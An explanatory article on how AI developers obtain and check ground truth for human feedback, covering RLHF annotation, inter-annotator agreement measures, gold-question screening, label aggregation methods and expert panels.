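# Ground truth for human feedback: where it comes from and whose it is

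## What does it mean to check human judgment against ground truth?

In AI development, human feedback means the ratings, comparisons and corrections people give on the outputs of AI systems. For example, a worker might read two replies from a chatbot and pick the better one, or a doctor might mark an answer about drug interactions as safe or unsafe. Developers use these judgments to train and test their systems. Because people make mistakes and often disagree, developers also check the judgments against answers they take to be right.

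Ground truth is the usual name for the right answer. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) defines it as the true value of the concept a label is meant to capture. The paper adds that people may not know this value or may disagree about it, and that there may be no single true value. Researchers therefore use a stand-in called a gold label, which is an answer they treat as correct when scoring other answers. They score the answers of annotators, people whom a developer pays or recruits to label, rate or compare AI outputs.

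### From ratings to a trained model

Annotators matter so much because of a training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides it into four steps:

1. Annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness.
2. Where several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote.
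3. The developer uses the results to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly the annotators would rate any new output.
4. The language model produces fresh outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

The reward model replaces the annotators in scoring outputs that no person reads. A mistake that the annotators make consistently in the first step can show up in the fourth as a habit of the finished model.

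*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who among other things ranked outputs for some 33,000 prompts. The contractors then preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. The researchers were again measuring success by human preference, though labelers who had supplied no training data favored InstructGPT at about the same rate. They acknowledged that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves.

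In one method closely related to RLHF, a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code and the result serves as the reward, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains. In another, a language model grades each output against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. For work that no program can check, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision. Leading developers still employ people for this. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for paid workers. Outsiders know little about how companies collect such data. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that as of 2026 nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

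Developers have to check their raters before they train the reward model. They can test applicants before they rate anything, mix items with known answers into their ordinary work, or compare annotators with one another and drop some ratings before combining the rest. Training merges the individual ratings into the model's parameters, so later tests examine the model instead of the raters. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. An annotator who picks the less wrong answer has done the job properly, so the gold label for a comparison should mark the better answer, whether or not it is correct.

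### Two uses of a gold label

Researchers can use gold labels to decide which annotators to trust, treating the labels as correct and judging people against them. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a screening test, and a developer can keep testing annotators after hiring them.

The other use, which comes from research on scalable oversight, is to decide which method of supervision works. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of scalable oversight. The older one, from 2016, concerns making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. The newer one, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), concerns supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Under both definitions, the goal is to find methods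 that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot fully check unaided.

Such a method is hard to test because nobody can tell whether it worked on a task that nobody can check. Bowman and colleagues adopt a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The experimenters pick a task on which a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The judge in these experiments is the person or model whose verdict is being tested. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the usual measure, the gap between what non-experts achieve as supervisors and what experts achieve.

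In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key. Participants answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark and questions about a story of about 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to read. They could consult a chatbot that was often wrong. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

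This trial combined the two uses in an unusual way, because the researchers used the answer key to exclude the best participants. In each group of five, one person did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on the stories). The researchers left both out of the results because the experiment was about people who lack the needed skill.

When gold labels are used to screen annotators, a wrong label penalizes the annotator who was right and rewards those who share the researcher's mistake. When they are used to compare methods, scattered errors mostly shrink the differences between methods, but errors that favor one method's typical answers can put the wrong method first. This second danger is more serious because there is little practical experience to correct it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds no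 documented case of a frontier AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Agreement, and what it leaves out

Gold labels are expensive, and for many items nobody has any. The cheap substitute is to give the same items to several annotators and count how often they give the same label, which is inter-annotator agreement. A raw percentage misleads, since two people who label at random will also agree some of the time. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa, which Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, write as

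κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the share of items on which the two annotators agree. Aₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as before. The top of the fraction is their agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

Suppose two annotators sort 100 chatbot replies into harmful and harmless. Each calls 90 of them harmful, and they agree on 80. If they had labeled at random in those proportions, both would be expected to say "harmful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the replies and "harmless" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for 82% agreement by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. These totals are possible only if all 80 agreements are on replies that both called harmful, which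 means the annotators never agreed that a reply was harmless.

Kappa can also understate agreement. In a test reported in *ragR* (2026), two annotators judged whether a source supported each of 30 statements. They disagreed on only one, but kappa was 0 because one annotator had marked every statement as supported. When an annotator uses only one label, the observed agreement always equals the agreement expected by chance. A low kappa on lopsided data may therefore mean only that one label was rare. Harvey and colleagues note that the literature contains 22 agreement statistics, many of them mathematically equivalent, with no clear threshold for a good score. Many projects don't report any of them. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds no measurement of agreement with human raters in the papers behind several major benchmarks for AI agents, and finds that researchers working on RLHF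 annotation treat the omission as unremarkable.

Kappa measures one form of reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats. Another form is whether the same annotator gives the same answer a second time. Papers rarely check this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers did so. Validity is whether the measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. On questions with a right answer, validity requires reliability, because if annotators contradict each other, either someone is wrong or the categories do not fit. But reliable answers can still be invalid. Artstein and Poesio point out that two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

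Suppose two annotators without medical training judge 100 answers to medical questions, half of them correct. Both treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, so they approve the same 50 confident answers and reject the rest. They agree on every label, which gives a kappa of 1. But if the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, half of their labels are false. Adding a hundred annotators with the same habit would only make the result look more reliable. Finding the errors requires a standard from outside the group, such as a doctor's opinion.

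### Where the checking stops

The doctor's opinion is also a judgment, and anyone who checked it would be making another one. Researchers can't avoid this by collecting true answers for everything. As Harvey and colleagues observe, nobody would need annotators if those answers were available.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against trusting language models as graders, but relies on one for most of its own code-quality benchmark. The benchmark covers 54 directories of code. Senior engineers scored 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. The researchers then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. They acknowledge that this is the arrangement they warn against, but say the alternative was to have no benchmark. A good result on those 39 directories therefore means agreement with a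 model whose scores were close to the engineers' on other code.

Every project has to stop the regress somewhere, and researchers mostly do it in one of five ways:

- They supply the answers themselves, as Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) did in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* when one of the researchers labeled whether AI agents had refused their tasks.
- They ask experts, who know more than ordinary annotators but also err and disagree, sharply so over the mental health replies in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026).
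- They plant errors in a piece of work, and so know where those errors are.
- They choose tasks that a mechanical procedure can check, such as a proof checker, a test suite or an answer key.
- They treat agreement among the annotators as the answer, usually by keeping the majority's label, which some researchers call a silver label.

All five still depend on human judgment. Somebody wrote the test suite, and somebody decided which errors to plant and whether they resemble real ones. A good stopping point rests on a judgment that is easier to inspect than the ones it replaces. For example, reading one test suite closely takes less effort than rating ten thousand programs.

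### Three kinds of question

All this assumes that there is something for the gold label to be right about, which depends on the question.

Evidence settles some questions, such as whether a chatbot gave the correct maximum dose of a painkiller. A gold label for that question is a claim about the world that further evidence could overturn.

A community's standards settle other questions, such as whether people in a certain country would find a joke offensive. The answer is still a fact, but it is a fact about people, so the way to find it is a survey. Agreement among annotators is then the wrong test, as Coyne argues in a philosophical account of what annotators are for. If 60% of the community would take offense at each joke in a set, a panel that splits six to four on every joke matches the community exactly, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, will be close to zero.

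Asking annotators whether an item has the features a rule forbids can give a different result from asking them whether it breaks the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, pets in apartment buildings and forum comments, using 2,000 images or texts for each rule. Twenty people looked at each item and reported whether it had certain features, such as a short skirt, and the researchers worked out from the answers whether it broke the rule. Another twenty saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The rules mentioned only those features, yet the two procedures differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and by 20 for meals and pets, with the direct judgments more lenient. Telling the first group what the setting was did not remove the difference.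 If the factual answers had been used to produce gold labels, many of the direct judgments would have counted as mistakes.

Neither evidence nor a community's standards settle the remaining questions. For example, people who agree on all the risks of a legal but dangerous hobby, and who know exactly how opinion divides, can still disagree about whether an assistant should try to talk an adult out of it. Even if such questions have true answers, as some philosophers hold, no researcher has an answer key that the disputing parties would accept, so a gold label here records somebody's decision. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer such questions without holding any opinion, so the ratings may also carry little information.

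One rating can involve all three kinds. An annotator who compares two replies about vaccinating a child has to consider whether the medical claims are true, whether the tone would insult a worried parent, and how hard an assistant should push, but the interface records only a single click.

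## How are annotators screened and scored in practice?

The fullest public accounts of how AI companies choose and check annotators date from 2020 to 2022. OpenAI published two and Anthropic one. The accounts differ mainly in how strongly the researchers insisted that annotators agree with them.

### What the early papers disclosed

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained an OpenAI model to summarize Reddit posts. In earlier work on the same method, labelers had preferred summaries that the researchers thought were poor. This time the researchers used their own judgment as the standard for a good summary and trained the labelers to match it. During paid practice, new labelers sometimes saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. Those who reached a minimum speed and level of agreement with the researchers stayed on. After that,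 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare labelers, and they fired the lowest performers.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The difference between the two rates is within the margin of error, so the trained labelers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or the researchers may have deferred to each other.

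The researchers also tried discarding labels from workers with poor agreement, but the reward model did not improve. Keeping even the labels that workers gave with little confidence worked better than dropping them. This is probably because the reward model learned from tens of thousands of comparisons, so scattered mistakes partly cancelled out and a mediocre label still added some information.

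Ouyang and colleagues screened annotators for InstructGPT partly by how closely they agreed with the researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive content, ranked outputs, and wrote replies to delicate prompts. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement with their own labels on flagging and ranking, and a grade of 6 out of 7 on the replies, which they scored themselves. They then made the final choice subjectively. Coyne takes this as a sign that the annotators' job was to extend the designers' views.

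The screened labelers later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same vendors, hired without screening, agreed 77.3% of the time. There is no sign here that screening made labels more consistent, though the comparison wasn't designed to test screening and doesn't prove it was useless. The labeling instructions also changed during the project. Labelers put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a gold label written under the first instruction could be wrong under the second.

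Anthropic did little filtering of crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They spot-checked the workers' writing rather than their labels, because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies well. They concentrated on roughly 20 prolific workers who supplied about 80% of the data. On about 320 examples checked afterwards, researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

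The reward model trained on these labels nevertheless scored the better reply higher in 86% of a separate set of comparisons assembled by Anthropic researchers. In each of its three most confident mistakes, one reply admitted ignorance and the other sounded thorough but was misleading, and the model scored the misleading one higher. The worst case was an answer that put the number of US presidential electors at 270, when there are 538. Bai and colleagues had not expected crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred replies containing dead links. Training on many labels had apparently averaged out the workers' scattered disagreements, but it could not remove a habit they shared.

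### What is public about current practice

No account this detailed seems to be public for any of today's leading models. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists and contractors. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked guides for hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several replies.

OpenAI pays freelancers through a company called Handshake AI to write simulated work tasks. Each submission goes through two reviews at Handshake and one at OpenAI, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026), a secondhand e-commerce news item. Google says in a Guardian report, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, that raters' scores help it measure how well its systems work but "do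 not directly impact" its models.

The account above mostly lacks figures like those OpenAI published in 2020 and 2022, such as pass marks and agreement rates. Disclosure in general has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on openness, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That edition added questions and companies, and it covers much more than annotation, so the drop is weak evidence about disclosure on annotators in particular.

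Academic teams still print their procedures, which vary a great deal:

- For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), annotators judged videos after a trial of 30 items. The researchers inspected 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to someone else if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong.
- For *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which evaluates video talks made from research papers, candidates answered background questions. A language model graded their answers against gold ones, and 24 of 35 candidates got through.
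- For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two replies that might leak private information. They had to explain their choice in at least 12 words and describe every leak or omission they reported, and the software warned them about inconsistent labels. These checks need no answer key, but they test effort and consistency, not correctness.

An inspection like the one for *MultiWorldBench* can let through batches with many errors. If each label in a batch has a 20% chance of being wrong and the inspectors check 20 labels, they find two or fewer errors, and so pass the batch, about one time in five.

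### Hidden gold questions

An entry test measures annotators when they know they are being watched. To measure how they do in their regular work, a developer can mix in unmarked gold questions, whose answers it already has. Each annotator's score is the share of gold questions on which their answer matches the developer's.

Small numbers of questions make such scores unreliable. Suppose there are 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 15, the same 75% that Ouyang and colleagues used. If an annotator matches the key with probability p on each question, independently, the chance of passing is

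P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 15 to k = 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 20. The table compares this with a longer test that has the same 75% pass mark.

| How often the annotator matches the key | Chance of passing with 20 questions | Chance of passing with 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random clicking) | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.16 |
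| 80% | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.99 | almost 1 |

The short test is good at catching people who click at random but often fails to tell a 70% annotator from an 80% one, since the weaker of the two passes 42% of the time and the stronger fails one time in five. Repeating the test makes things worse if one failure means dismissal, because an 80% annotator has only a 27% chance of passing all six rounds. Adding up the scores across rounds would avoid this without any extra testing.

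The table's figures also hold only if the key is right. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which gives a rough idea of how wrong a key can be. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each researcher finds it with probability r, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so r² + (1 − r)² = 0.73, which makes r about 0.84. A perfect annotator would then match one researcher's labels only 84% of the time, and would fail the 20-question test about one time in eleven. A developer can reduce this risk by having several people agree on the key, or by leaving out questions they disagree on.

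### What happens to a dissenter

An annotator might match the answer key 90% of the time on most kinds of question but disagree with whoever wrote it about one kind. For example, the key's writer might think it harmful to tell an adult frankly how a legal drug works, while the annotator thinks it harmful not to. The annotator would then contradict the key on every question of that kind.

This person passes with probability 0.99 if the test has no such questions, 0.90 if two of the 20 are disputed, and 0.51 if four are. With five, the annotator has to get all 15 of the others right, which happens with probability 0.9¹⁵, or 0.21. That is half the chance of the careless annotator who is right 70% of the time on everything. With six disputed questions, the dissenter cannot pass.

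The effect on the workforce is large. Suppose 20% of applicants hold the dissenting view, the test has five disputed questions, and everyone is otherwise equally careful. Dissenters would then make up about 5% of those hired. Agreement among annotators would rise, and anyone looking only at agreement would conclude that the screening had improved quality.

*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas between conflicting values, uses a test of this kind. Candidates needed a master's degree and a score of 85 out of 100 on a written test. They then labeled 50 samples and had to reach a kappa of 0.75 against expert labels. If there were two equally common labels, that would allow at most six disagreements. A disagreement about a dilemma may be a mistake or a different view of it, but both lower kappa equally, so the test selects people who already weigh values much as the experts do.

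A developer could limit the damage by using only screening questions that have a demonstrable answer, or by asking annotators who fail the screening to explain their answers before rejecting them. Removing annotators for other reasons can also change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators who often contradicted themselves, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

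### Attentive people who miss the same errors

Many hidden checks test only whether people are paying attention. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that attention can guarantee little. In their study, crowdworkers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs sometimes saw a reply that the model had written for a different prompt. They rated it below the genuine reply more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading.

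In a second experiment with a similar setup, the researchers secretly told the models to write in an authoritative or hesitant tone. Crowdworkers marked errors in the replies, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error as a comparison. Crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall, and missed more of them when the reply sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in hesitant replies than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because hesitant replies were shorter and made fewer claims.

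The researchers acknowledge that their own labels, which are also a form of ground truth, could be wrong. The models are from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different today. But the explanation they favor, that checking a fact takes work while tone is obvious at a glance, does not depend on the model. A gold question that shows a confident reply containing a false statement would catch annotators who rely on tone instead of checking facts, as long as whoever wrote the key had checked the statement. A gold question about relevance will not catch them.

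### Scoring annotators without a key

When there are no gold labels, developers can use the annotators' answers to score each other. The simplest way is to check how often each annotator disagrees with the majority. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time. But majority voting lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, again independently, the majority is right 32% of the time, and with 25 such annotators it is right about 15% of the time.

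When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label from three labelers, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have reached 81% if the labelers' mistakes were independent and the researchers were always right. Noise in the researchers' own labels, rather than errors the labelers shared, explains most of the shortfall. If each researcher is right 84% of the time, as estimated above, the predicted agreement drops to about 78%.

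A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the right answers and the annotators' error rates together. It works like this:

1. Start with a guess at the right label for each item, usually the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and work out how often each annotator gives each label when the right one is "harmful" and when it is "harmless". Also work out how common each label is.
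3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, so that annotators with lower error rates count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. For item i and a possible label k,

P(k is right for item i) ∝ πₖ × ∏ⱼ P(annotator j gives the label they gave | k is right)

where πₖ is how common label k is, and the product runs over everyone who labeled the item. Suppose the two labels are equally common and the current estimates put Ana at 90% accuracy and Ben and Carl at 60% each. Ana calls a reply harmful and the other two call it harmless. The evidence for "harmful" is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for "harmless" to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The reply is therefore harmful with probability 0.8, and Ana outvotes the other two.

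The method works well when annotators make mistakes independently and are right more often than not. If they are usually wrong, it fails without warning. Five annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce the same pattern of answers as five who are each right 60% of the time on items with the opposite true labels. The answers alone can't distinguish the two cases, and starting from the majority vote leads to the wrong labels when annotators are usually wrong.

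Shared bias is a more likely problem in practice. In the earlier example of medical answers, a confident tone was no guide to accuracy. Suppose three annotators judge those answers by tone, while two others check the facts and are right 90% of the time. The three always form a majority, so the first guess at the right labels depends only on which answers sound confident. The three agree with that guess every time, and the two fact-checkers agree with it only half the time, no better than chance. The next step gives all the weight to the three, so the labels stay the same. Half of the final labels are wrong, and a developer who paid or fired people by these scores would lose the only two who checked the facts. A few gold questions about facts would prevent this.

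### Paying people to be honest

Economists have approached the same problem through incentives. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and each annotator independently judges a reply correctly 80% of the time. If one annotator judges a reply harmful, the chance that a second does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the first judges it harmless, the chance that the second judges it harmful is 32%. The developer uses the first annotator's report to choose between these two forecasts, then charges a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the second annotator's report (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). An annotator who judges a reply harmful expects a penalty of about 0.22 for reporting that judgment and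 about 0.35 for lying.

This depends on the second annotator being honest. If everyone agrees to call every reply harmless without reading it, each forecast is 32%, each outcome is 0, and the penalty falls to 0.10, so the annotators earn more by ignoring the task. Later versions reduce this incentive by subtracting the agreement two people would reach on unrelated items. They still don't stop annotators from coordinating on something easy to see, such as length or tone, when doing so lets them agree more often than careful reading does. The original scheme also requires the developer to know the 80% and the share of harmful replies in advance, and the annotators to believe the same figures.

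Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not need those figures. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for answer k is

log (share of people who gave k / average predicted share for k)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 30% of annotators call a reply manipulative, and the average prediction was 20%. They score log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The 70% who disagree, against an average prediction of 80%, score about −0.13. The minority therefore comes out ahead, because its answer was more common than people expected. This differs sharply from a gold-question test, which would penalize the same people for departing from the key.

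The reasoning is that people who hold a view treat it as some evidence that others hold it too, so an honest answer is the one most likely to be more common than others predict. This works only if the group is large, its members would all draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, and each trusts the others to be honest. Annotators must also be able and willing to estimate percentages for every item, which is a lot to ask of someone rating hundreds of chatbot replies.

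Both methods aim at honesty, but an honest person can be mistaken. Prelec and two colleagues later adapted the idea to look for the truth, choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. This works only if some people know the answer and know that it is not widely known. In the medical example, it would need fact-checkers who realize that their colleagues judge answers by their tone.

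### A committee of models as the answer key

Annotators can also be checked against reward models. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) did this with the data that Bai and colleagues had released. They picked eight "gold" models with high scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and counted how many agreed with each human label. All eight agreed with 37% of the labels, and none agreed with 7%. For more than a quarter of the data, at most three agreed, and the researchers took this as a sign of unreliable feedback.

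Some of the labels are bad. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the crowdworker preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and some toys. The researchers also had three people recheck 40 examples from each level of agreement, and these people were more likely to agree with an original label when more models agreed with it. But they also found many pairs in which both replies were bad, especially in the data on harm. Those pairs have no better reply to identify, so the quarter is not an error rate.

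The eight models' rank on RewardBench is one reason to trust their corrections of human labels, but one of them scored 50.7% on that test's hard chat questions, about what guessing would give. Using eight models is another reason, but it helps only if they make different mistakes. The paper's appendix shows that at least five of the eight had trained on the Anthropic data they were now judging, and at least six on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose ratings came from GPT-4. Training on the disputed labels should have made those five more likely to agree with them, so the cases where they disagree may deserve extra attention. But where all eight disagree with the human, they may just have learned the same preferences from the same source, like the annotators who go by tone.

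Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data by reversing the human labels that none of the eight models matched and removing the harm-related pairs where only one to three did. GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data at least as good as one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Another RewardBench model also scored it higher, but scored a model trained with a cruder rule slightly higher still. That rule reversed every label matched by fewer than four models. No human judges compared the finished models, so these tests don't show whether people would also prefer the one trained on the cleaned data. The best evidence in the paper is the re-reading by three people, which supports using such committees modestly, to choose which labels a person should check again.

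### Working conditions and ratings by chatbot

Annotators often know little about how they are judged. *I Work in Hollywood* is a writer's account of getting a first AI training contract in September 2025 after ten applications, about 20 unpaid hours of tests and an interview with an AI recruiter. Tests like these select for the ability to afford unpaid work as well as for good judgment.

How annotators are paid also affects how carefully they work. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on a platform where they could pay by the hour, but workers paid by the task produced data much faster. Workers paid by the task lose money when they stop to check a fact, which may partly explain why confident errors get through, though Hosking and colleagues did not test this.

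*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for letting a chatbot do the work. One contractor said that people get caught "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that it bans the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the data is affected.

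The scoring methods described above are badly suited to catching annotators who use a chatbot. A good chatbot may match the gold labels as often as a careful person does. Two annotators who use the same chatbot will agree with each other unusually often, so Dawid and Skene's method would give them more weight and peer prediction would pay them more. If the question is factual, their labels may still be accurate. But if the developer wants to know people's preferences, the labels would reflect the chatbot's instead, including any bias toward a confident tone.

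OpenAI's projects instead rely on other contractors to spot AI use. A guide that Cox obtained forbids these reviewers to use AI detection tools, which it calls unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The guide also tells them not to reveal what made them suspicious, because workers could then hide AI use better. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it leaves an honest worker who writes quickly and often uses dashes with no way to answer the charge. Nobody can tell how often the reviewers are wrong without cases where it is known for certain whether the worker used AI.

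Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. Gold questions would easily catch the random answers. They would also catch the deliberately bad ones, unless the contractor could recognize the gold questions and answer only those properly.

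## How reliable are expert panels as a source of gold labels?

A hidden test question catches bad annotators only if its recorded answer is right. On subjects such as medicine or law, developers usually get that answer from an expert, or from several if they can afford it. An expert panel is a group of specialists whose separate answers are turned into one gold label by a fixed procedure.

### How a panel makes a label

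Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe one such procedure in detail. They work with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in panels looking good. Their first subject was how chatbots handle the news. The experts judged whether a reply cites good sources and whether it is politically neutral. The procedure has six steps:

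1. The researchers give candidates practice cases, some of them ambiguous, and select people who reason carefully. They also look for a spread of professions and viewpoints.
2. Senior experts explain in interviews how they would judge real AI outputs. A small in-house group turns the interviews into a written standard, a set of rules with examples.
3. Other experts, mostly people who didn't help write the standard, label a set of replies without seeing one another's answers.
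4. The researchers measure how well the labels agree.
5. A senior expert adjudicates, choosing the final label wherever the others disagree. If the disagreement runs deep, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.
6. If agreement was too low, senior experts look for ambiguities in the standard and revise it.

The measure in the fourth step is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how often two labels for the same item differ, and Dₑ is how often they would differ by chance. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement, but alpha also works for more than two annotators. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for at least 0.67, the lowest value from which Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, would draw even tentative conclusions. He recommended at least 0.80 for firm conclusions.

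Only independent labeling can show whether experts already agree, because selection, revision and adjudication help to produce agreement. Agreement produced this way may still be useful, since a clearer rule fixes a real problem if two experts disagreed because the old rule was vague. But a rule can also raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one. For source quality, the experts sorted each source into one of six types, such as scholarly or journalistic, and marked whether a state controlled it. A formula then turned these labels into a score from 0 to 100. Alpha for the source types was 0.83, so experts can tell a think tank from a newspaper, but this agreement is not evidence that the formula scores think tanks fairly.

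A fairer test is to have people who didn't write the standard apply it to new replies, as Goldfarb and colleagues did with two experts. Alpha for neutrality was 0.72 on the new replies, down from 0.79 on the set used to tune the automated judge. For political lean it was 0.65, just below the threshold they had set. About 100 of the 160 new replies failed the neutrality test, and with that split two experts would disagree by chance on 47%. An alpha of 0.72 therefore means they disagreed on about 13%, or 21 replies. The gold label for each of those is one senior expert's opinion. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have set different labels.

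One defence of expertise relies on 2009 work in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that expert intuition is reliable where the world is regular enough to learn and experts get long practice with feedback. Diagnosing a disease can meet both conditions. Judging political neutrality seems less likely to meet them, since no later event shows a journalist which articles were neutral.

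### Hidden claims with known answers

Agreement among experts doesn't show how often they are wrong. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) measured this by slipping claims with known answers into the experts' work. The experts were checking deep research reports, which are long documents that AI agents write after searching the literature.

The researchers recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant fields, including public health, education and control theory. Each expert wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and AI systems wrote reports on them. The expert picked the three reports they felt most confident checking, then judged about 40 sentences in each that had been chosen because they were important or likely to be wrong. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

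The final test set has 621 claims, of which 143 were hidden tests. For 120 of these, the researchers had changed a genuine sentence to make it false, imitating errors they had seen AI models make. One change swapped the findings of two papers. Another turned one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacteria into one per 300. A third presented a trait as the main factor behind language students' listening scores, when it was one of several. The other 23 claims were true, and the researchers had checked each against its cited source. A month after the experiment, the researchers showed the experts how the test claims had been made, and the experts accepted 99.3% of the answers.

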